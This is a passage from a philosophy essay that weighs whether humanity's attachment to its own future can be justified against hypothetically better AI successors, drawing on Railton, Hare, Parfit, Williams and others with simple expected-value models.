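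Suppose 100 civilisations face this choice, and in 30 of them the successors really would be better. People recognise this in 24 of the 30, but in 14 of the other 70 they believe it falsely. So 38 civilisations believe that their successors would be better, and 24 of them are right, which makes *p* about 0.63. If all 38 gave way, they would gain 2,400 units and lose 2,800. An attachment strong enough to stop all of them would therefore be better on the whole, although 24 of them would miss out on a better future. If wishful thinking were less common and only 7 civilisations made the mistake, giving way would gain 2,400 units and lose 1,400, and the same attachment would do more harm than good.

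People can also wait and investigate. Suppose they would lose 5 units by doing so, including the loss from delay, and the investigation would give the right answer nine times in ten. At *p* = 0.8, people who acted on the result could expect 72 − 4 − 5 = 63 units.

| Chance that the successors are better | Give way now | Never give way | Investigate, then follow the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −20 | 0 | 41 |
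| 0.8 | 40 | 0 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 85 | 0 | 79.5 |

At 0.8, then, it is a mistake either to give way at once or never to give way. At 0.95, people are already so likely to be right that the investigation is not worthwhile.

A utilitarian might object that *G* could be enormous. AI Frontiers describes AI systems that could be far more numerous than we are and feel far more pleasure. If *G* were 1,000 and *L* still 200, giving way would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above one sixth, so even a rather doubtful belief would justify it.

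But *G* is huge only if such creatures could not coexist with humanity. AI Frontiers also describes a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which 99.99 per cent of resources go to AI systems with an exceptional capacity for well-being and the remaining 0.01 per cent go to human beings. If sharing on those terms is possible, removing humanity frees only that 0.01 per cent. Shiller's small human communities would also need few resources.

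AI Frontiers objects that nobody could control the outcome so precisely, and that people may have to choose between keeping humanity safe and making a vast amount of AI happiness possible. That may be true, in which case the model would apply with a large *G*. But if sharing is possible, impartial value gives hardly any reason for extinction, though it gives much less support to people who want humans to keep most of the universe.

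### What present lives would lose

Attachment to humanity's future may also do good now. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live normal lifespans but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, everyone has become infertile. As Altshuler explains in *The Significance of Future Generations* (2020), Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that many activities would then stop seeming worthwhile and people would lose interest in them. Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death.

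Cancer research is the clearest example, since it may take longer than a lifetime and would have nobody left to help. But someone who loves brewing or stamp collecting usually hopes that others will keep it up too. Scheffler's critics think he exaggerates. Harry Frankfurt argued that art and friendship would still be worthwhile, and Susan Wolf argued that people might value one another more. The disagreement is largely about how many activities would lose their point, and by how much.

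Whether AI successors could fill the place of future people in Scheffler's argument, which is not about AI, depends on what they would be like. Altshuler points out that all of Scheffler's examples involve future generations who carry on from us. He thinks that if a culture with no interest in anything we did replaced ours, the result would look very much like the asteroid scenario. He is not worried about cultures that gradually merge, because the newcomers can build on what others have made. By the same reasoning, AI successors who read our novels and continued our arguments might preserve a good deal of the meaning in present lives. They would not preserve the point of cancer research if they could not get cancer. Railton thought that a wider point of view could make someone's work mean more to her, and some people may find it deeply meaningful to help create such successors.

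The loss of meaning therefore counts mainly against replacement that is abrupt or complete. A consequentialist would also weigh this loss against the other effects of replacement. If 8 billion people each lost a tenth of what makes their lives worthwhile, that would be as bad as 800 million entirely wasted lives, but a large enough gain for thousands of later generations could still outweigh it.

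In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener gives a different reason for caring more about people now alive. He imagines Leah, who teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and does not really understand the philosophy. Her life seems inauthentic because she promotes something whose value she cannot appreciate. People a million years from now may have become entirely AI, and may enjoy performances with moving magnets that we could not perceive. Riedener argues that if we devoted ourselves to their good, we would be rather like Leah, since we have almost no idea what that good would consist of.

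We would also have little to do with how their lives turned out. In one example, Egan donates sperm and Djamila raises the child with great care. The child's happy life gives more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because it reflects her character and concerns in a way it does not reflect his. Our influence on the distant future would be like Egan's influence on the child. Riedener's argument depends on there being several kinds of objective good, and he accepts that if pleasure were the only good, we could care about it authentically in anyone. He also thinks we should do a good deal more for the distant future than we do now.

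Riedener's argument offers limited support to someone who loves humanity, because any reason it gives us to care less about distant AI successors applies equally to human descendants who are just as strange to us. It favours people alive now and in the next few centuries, regardless of which species comes later. Riedener allows that the flourishing of humanity as a species may be a goal we can genuinely appreciate, though it doesn't outweigh everything else. He also means his reasons to hold even when acting on them does less good. A consequentialist can agree that authentic and meaningful lives are better, but she must then add their value to that of everyone else's lives.

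### When attachment does harm

In the model, carrying on has a value of zero, which favors attachment too much. Shiller sees people's attachment to their own species in how little they care about other animals. If people can ignore pain in creatures that obviously feel it, they could ignore it more easily in software, especially when taking it seriously would be expensive. According to AI Frontiers, there is already some inconclusive evidence that AI models behave as if they felt pain and pleasure.

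Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems have welfare, and that if they do, people who put humanity first would mistreat them, causing a loss of 30 units. Carrying on then has an expected value of −15. At *p* = 0.6, giving way has an expected value of −20, so carrying on is still slightly better. If the loss from mistreatment were 50 units, carrying on would have an expected value of −25, and giving way would be better.

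The size of this drawback depends on what people are attached to. A mother can love her own child without being cruel to other children, and someone can want humanity to survive without believing that nothing else matters. A consequentialist has reason to encourage that kind of attachment and to discourage contempt for everything nonhuman. But loyalty to a group has often made people callous to outsiders, so it is uncertain whether they can reliably have the attachment without the contempt.

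*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) would deal with the problem of replacement by changing the basic theory, weighting each individual's concern for others by how closely connected they are. On this view, parents may care most about their own children, and humanity has no duty to let happier machines replace it. But a commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* points out that people often feel more connected to others of their own sex or race, and complains that the paper gives the family dog about three quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. If connection is basic, it is hard to explain why some of these preferences are acceptable and others are not. An indirect consequentialist can judge each preference by its effects on everyone, including any AI systems that can suffer.

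Impartial value can also count against an attachment to humanity that makes people refuse to ask whether AI systems feel anything, because waiting is worthwhile only if people use the time to find out.

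## Does the justification hold if successors are known to be better?

Suppose that people do use the time, and find beyond reasonable doubt that the AI successors would be conscious and that their lives and civilisation would be far better than ours. But humanity cannot survive alongside them, even in a few small communities. Suppose also that giving way would not mean killing anyone. People would stop having children, and the last of them would die of old age about a century later. The judgement that this future is better already allows for their grief and for any projects that lost their point.

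Perhaps nobody could ever know all this, but the case is worth considering because the indirect defence of attachment to humanity rested mostly on the danger of making a mistake, which is absent here. In the earlier model, the chance that the successors are better is now 1, so giving way is worthwhile if there is anything to gain. Railton, Hare and Parfit did not discuss a case like this. The verdicts that follow extend their theories to it, and any of the three might have disagreed.

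### One choice instead of many

On Railton's view, it would be wrong to keep humanity going, because a better course is open. His wording gives only weak support for avoiding this conclusion. He describes the consequentialist's aim as the realisation of "human value" and quotes William Frankena's remark that "Morality is made for man, not man for morality", but he adds in a note that the remark could be modified to include all sentient beings. The goods he lists, such as knowledge, autonomy and beauty, are also not obviously ones that only humans can have. He mentions utility monsters, imaginary creatures who benefit so much from whatever they receive that the greatest total good might require giving them nearly everything, but sets them aside as unrealistic. The successors in this case would be rather like them, and an impartial version of his theory has to favour the successors.

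The character that leads people to resist might still be the best they could have. But Juan's defence depended on a long series of choices in which the losses were small and the gains frequent. A single choice with enormous stakes is much harder to defend this way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attachment to humanity's future makes the world better by 3 units a year, because people plan further ahead and take more care of what they leave behind. Over 1,000 years it does 3,000 units of good. Then it leads people to refuse to give way to better successors, which makes the world a million units worse. Without the attachment, the world would have been 997,000 units better off.

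People who acquired the attachment long ago could not have foreseen this. If the chance of facing the choice had seemed to be 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would have been 1,000 units, and the attachment would still have been worth having. At 1 in 100, the expected loss would have been 10,000 units, and the attachment would not have been worth having. A Victorian who loved humanity therefore has a good defence based on what she could have expected, while people who are already building AI that might replace us have a weaker one. Railton prefers to judge by actual outcomes, and by that standard the attachment turned out to be a misfortune whatever people could have expected.

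The figures also depend on the assumption that people must either have the attachment and refuse or not have it at all. Juan faced a choice like that because the weeks when he should have stayed at home were so much like all the others, but the end of humanity would be unmistakable. People might therefore love humanity and make one exception, just as a woman can love her house all her life and still agree, after years of argument, that the town should knock it down to build a hospital.

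In another note, Railton allows that an act may not be right after all if doing it even once would completely destroy a good disposition. This could help Juan, who has years of marriage ahead of him. It is less help to people deciding whether there should be any later generations, because little time would remain for their attachment to do good. They would still need to love one another during that last century, but they could presumably do so without insisting that more generations follow.

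Perhaps some people could not make the exception. Railton calls certain commitments, such as those of parent to child and patriot to country, "remarkably non-contingent". If loyalty to humanity is like this, the best character people could have may be one that makes them resist. But this would be true only if losing the loyalty did more harm than keeping it, which is very unlikely if the gain at stake is large enough.

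### What would an archangel choose?

Hare wanted people to rely on their intuitive principles most of the time, but he thought they needed critical thinking for unusual cases like this one. People learned to be loyal to humanity without considering better successors. That loyalty conflicts with the principle that everyone's good counts equally, and people would have years to think about it.

Hare holds that a principle at the critical level can be as specific as we like, as long as it does not refer to particular individuals. Someone could therefore frame a principle for exactly this situation. But by Hare's argument from the word "ought", she would have to accept that principle even if she were one of the successors, and in this case that means giving way to them. Nagel's objection to that argument applies here too, since "Every kind of being should defend its own" is also a universal principle.

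It is also unclear who the parties are. Hare's method takes account of what the parties want, and successors whom nobody has built yet do not want anything. If they already exist and are waiting for room, their wishes have to count, but if they are only a plan, the people now alive may be the only parties, and most of them presumably want humanity to continue. Calling the future with successors *better* assumes that good lives count in its favour even if nobody yet exists to want them. A consequentialist who rejects that assumption can refuse on impartial grounds to build the successors, so the conflict does not arise for her.

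Hare warned that people under pressure "cook" their critical thinking to suit themselves. If we taught children to give way as soon as they knew their successors were better, some would give way when they only thought they knew. An archangel might therefore want humans to learn a simple loyalty to humanity and feel it strongly. Anyone who really knew should still override that loyalty, as the captain in *The Cruel Sea* overrode his principle when he dropped the depth charges, and Hare would expect that person to feel anguish about it.

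Hare would not accept that she does wrong whatever she does. Some philosophers believe such tragic situations exist, but Hare compares a person caught between two inviolable principles to "a rat in an insoluble maze" and says it is time to turn to reason. For someone who agrees with him about impartiality, the anguish is therefore a sign of a good upbringing, and it gives her no reason to change her mind.

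### Clare's excuses

Parfit's closest example is the Imagined Case in *Blameless Wrongdoing*, a section of *Reasons and Persons*, where Clare saves her child instead of the strangers. People who resist better successors would find it harder than Clare did to claim that they could not have foreseen the harm or changed their feelings in time. They can see the conflict coming, and if the replacement takes a century, they have time to raise their children with different loyalties.

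Clare also says her love is among the best motives she could have. The same may be true of many people's attachment to humanity, because that attachment is hard to separate from love for particular people. A man who loves his grandchildren usually hopes they will have grandchildren too. It might be wrong for him to rid himself of that hope, and he might deserve no blame if he could not bring himself to welcome the successors.

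Some acts of resistance may still be blameworthy. Parfit holds that consequentialists should blame people when blaming them would make the outcome better. He adds that they should perhaps reserve blame for acts that people believe will make the outcome *much* worse, since blame may lose its effect if they use it too often. Someone who knowingly prevents a far better future would be an obvious candidate for blame.

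Some of those who resist might appeal not only to a feeling but also to a belief that humanity has a special importance no other beings could have, however good their lives. This belief could have done much good, perhaps by making people more careful with weapons that could kill everyone. But, like Martha's belief after her hypnosis, it would not be true just because it was useful. If impartial value is the correct standard, the belief is false, and its past benefits do not make it a reason to resist now.

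The mistake would be worse if consequentialism had effaced itself and, in Parfit's phrase, the cord had been cut. People would see no reason to reconsider when they learned about the successors, because they had never thought humanity's importance depended on how good anyone's life was. Nobody could then count on a later generation to correct the mistake.

### Grief, refusal and prevention

The indirect defence justifies some expressions of attachment to humanity better than others, and it is strongest for grief and hope. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something better. For instance, we might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid to build a finer one on the same spot. Cohen accepted that a large enough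 gain could outweigh this reason, but thought it would then be fitting to lament what we had lost as well as celebrate what we had gained.

A consequentialist can agree, if only because the grief would do little harm and because people who could see humanity end without regret would probably have been colder to one another all along. Railton says in a note that people who expect humanity to destroy itself may understandably feel that everything has lost its point, or want to enjoy themselves in the meantime. The last generations would need something to keep them from despair, and hope that the evidence was wrong might help, as long as they did not act on it.

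A private refusal to help is harder to justify. Suppose an engineer named Ruth resigns because she can't bear to work on the machines that will replace humanity. If someone equally good takes her job a month later, a civilisation that might last a million years will begin a month late. That delay is a loss in impartial value, so Ruth may have acted wrongly, much as Juan did when he went to see Linda. But her reluctance may come from a character worth having, and someone who could do the work without qualms might be a worse colleague and friend. This defence gets weaker as she becomes harder to replace. If nobody else could do the work, her resignation would have the same effect as a ban.

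The defence almost entirely fails when a government decides to prevent the replacement. The whole of the better future is at stake, and the decision follows long deliberation, so it can't be excused as a good habit misfiring. Institutions, unlike Clare, can also keep people's feelings out of a decision without changing those feelings. For example, courts bar a judge from presiding at her son's trial without requiring her to stop loving him.

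Each ordinary citizen has far less influence than those in power, but this is a weaker excuse than it seems. Suppose that 100 million people vote on the question and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding it. If the better future is worth 10 billion units more, a vote against it reduces the expected value by 100 units. That may well be more good than the voter could do in any other way that day.

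Citizens do have a better excuse if they know less. The evidence might convince every expert and still be too hard for most people to check, so they would have to take someone's word for it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people find the risks of AI painful to think about, and that this makes them more receptive to ideologies that present our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Citizens could reasonably suspect that officials and companies had fallen for one of these. Until citizens had good evidence of their own, their stubbornness would be a useful safeguard, for the same reasons as when everyone was uncertain.

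Officials who know that the successors are better cannot use that excuse. They may still have an impartial reason to go slowly, since imposing the end of humanity on people who did not want it would require a frightening amount of force, and Shiller did not defend forcing it on anyone. But this is a reason to persuade people first, and it does not justify an official who is so attached to humanity that she stops people from giving way to successors when they have chosen to.

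### Loyalty without permission

So far, attachment to humanity has needed a justification in terms of impartial value, and in the hardest case that justification fails. Williams thought it never needed one. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. Critics of "speciesism", a preference for one's own species, sometimes assume that people who favour human beings must think the universe favours them too. Williams replies that such people need only think human beings are more important *to us*. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we do everything we can to get them out, without first asking what is so valuable about them.

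Williams ends with a story about aliens that closely resembles the case of AI successors. The aliens are benevolent and reasonable, and they have run peaceful societies much more successfully than we have. They propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist, and Williams expects the utilitarians to collaborate. He then imagines that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. A utilitarian who was reluctant to agree could not be sure that her reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

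On this view, learning that the successors would be better changes much less than a consequentialist supposes. We would know how their future scores by a certain standard, but we would still have to decide whether to care about that standard more than we care about our own kind. Williams says that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have. We seldom need to spell it out, because no other creature we know of can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

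AI successors could do that, however, which weakens his argument. Williams allows that we might one day meet creatures with a point of view on our activities that we could respect. The successors would have such a point of view, and their lives would matter to them. A consequentialist can say this without assuming a cosmic scale of importance. She only has to deny that things matter less because they matter to somebody else.

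Williams also attacks the idea, used by many utilitarians, of an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. He thinks that sharing this observer's experience for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare and would make us want to annihilate the planet. Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu reply that the observer would take in happiness too. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by comparing the case to the passage in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau thinks no sane and decent person could take in all that suffering and calmly weigh it against the pleasures.

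This is probably true, but it does not show that the impartial standard is mistaken. Railton and Hare never asked anyone to feel the whole world's suffering at once, and they would say that a standard can be correct even if nobody could bear to think about it constantly. The argument is better evidence that impartial concern could not be the whole of a human life.

### My family and my species

Nina Panickssery defends a similar loyalty in the blog post *Why I am not a successionist*. Successionists think we should welcome our replacement by superior AI. Panickssery concedes that a definition of value that made biological humans essential would be hard to justify. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

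Her example is powerful, but partly because of what she would have to do to her relatives. Sterilising people against their will is a terrible wrong whoever comes afterwards. If her relatives freely decided not to have children, and happier strangers later moved into their house, she might be very sad, but it is not obvious that anyone would have done wrong.

Panickssery says that biology hardwired her preference. One commenter answers that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who vigorously oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. So the origin of a preference does not justify it. She could reply that she endorses her preference on reflection, while he does not endorse his urge. Most people would probably endorse their preference for their own families in the same way. But she does not claim that everyone should share her preference. In the discussion below the post, she says it would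 be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She hopes to work with the many people who already feel as she does about humanity. That is a sensible basis for an alliance, but it gives no argument to someone who feels differently.

Pugh and his co-authors look for a reason that would go further. They define a *reason of partiality* as one that comes from an attachment people value for its own sake. Such a reason may permit a man to save his drowning brother instead of two strangers. But sharing a person's race or sex would plainly not permit him to save that person instead of two others, so they need to explain why some attachments count and others do not. They tentatively suggest that humans share a biological and cultural history in which they developed the capacities that set them apart from other animals.

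They test the idea with two imagined fires, in each of which you can save only one of two beings. In the first, the choice is between a permanently unconscious human being and a benevolent extraterrestrial who can think, feel and plan as we do. They believe you should save the extraterrestrial. In the second, both can think, feel and plan in this way, and it seems permissible to save the human being. The partiality is therefore real but weak, and it applies only after people have met their more stringent duties to everyone with these capacities.

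They discuss using technology to enhance human beings, not AI, but we can apply their reasoning to the stipulated case. If the successors already exist and will die unless we make room for them, a weak preference for humanity could not justify letting them die. If nobody has made them yet, no one needs rescuing, and a weak reason to keep what we have might be enough, unless we also have a strong duty to create the best lives we can. Shiller thinks we have a reason of that kind. Many people who accept partiality towards family and friends would deny this, and for them the question is much less one-sided than it is for a consequentialist.

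### Is it like loyalty to a race?

The impartialist can reply that a racist also says "He's one of us", and we do not accept it from him. Singer, whom Grau quotes, compares siding with one's species to saying "my tribe, right or wrong". Singer would answer Williams's question with "I'm on the side that does what is right" if a fair-minded and well-informed judge found that only our removal could prevent much greater injustice and misery.

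Williams had tried to block the comparison with racism and sexism. He says that when racists and sexists have to justify themselves, they seldom rely on race or sex alone, but rationalise with false claims about intelligence or moral character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that a fact about us can be deep without being necessary. Grau also points out that Williams did not think this difference proved that loyalty to humanity is not a prejudice.

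The depth of an attachment doesn't prove that people are entitled to it, and Savulescu's imaginary racist is a real difficulty for the view that it does. Even if he sincerely cared about race for its own sake and told no lies about anyone, we would still condemn him. The depth of an attachment does show how much people would lose by giving it up, and an impartialist can take that loss into account.

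Shared history does not settle this either, because nations and races have histories too. Pugh and colleagues discuss another test, from the philosopher John Cottingham, under which a partiality is justified if any plausible plan for human flourishing would have to include it. Love of one's family passes this test, and racism fails it because people have better lives without it. But the test makes the justification depend on the partiality's effects, much as Railton and Hare do. And if it counts only *human* flourishing, it already favors humanity over the successors.

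A better answer might be that loyalty to a group can take different forms. We condemn the racist mainly for how he treats other people. We feel differently about a small people who want their language and way of life to survive, and Williams observes that critics of group loyalty are often sympathetic when the group is weak. Humanity would be a weak group next to far more capable successors, and someone who wanted it to survive need not despise the successors or wish to rule them. Even so, few people would think that a small nation may protect its way of life by denying good lives to a much larger number of people who already exist.

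Savulescu suggests that people could resist out of self-interest even if morality required them to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether a universal morality could justify resistance. Self-interest also gives people little reason to resist a gradual replacement. The last human beings would lose no years of their own lives, so they would be trying to protect something other than themselves.

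Someone loyal to humanity would not necessarily oppose AI successors. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon. We would probably not mind very much, and he concludes that species does not matter to us. Grau replies that the discovery would show only that biologists' definition of a species does not matter. In the everyday sense of "human being", which is older than genetics, our silicon neighbours would still be human beings. Panickssery herself would accept very gradual change in which each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, and she thinks she might even accept a faithful, speeded-up simulation of her family's evolution. If AI successors developed from human life in a similar way, a person could welcome them out of loyalty to humanity, without first asking whether they were better from an impartial point of view.
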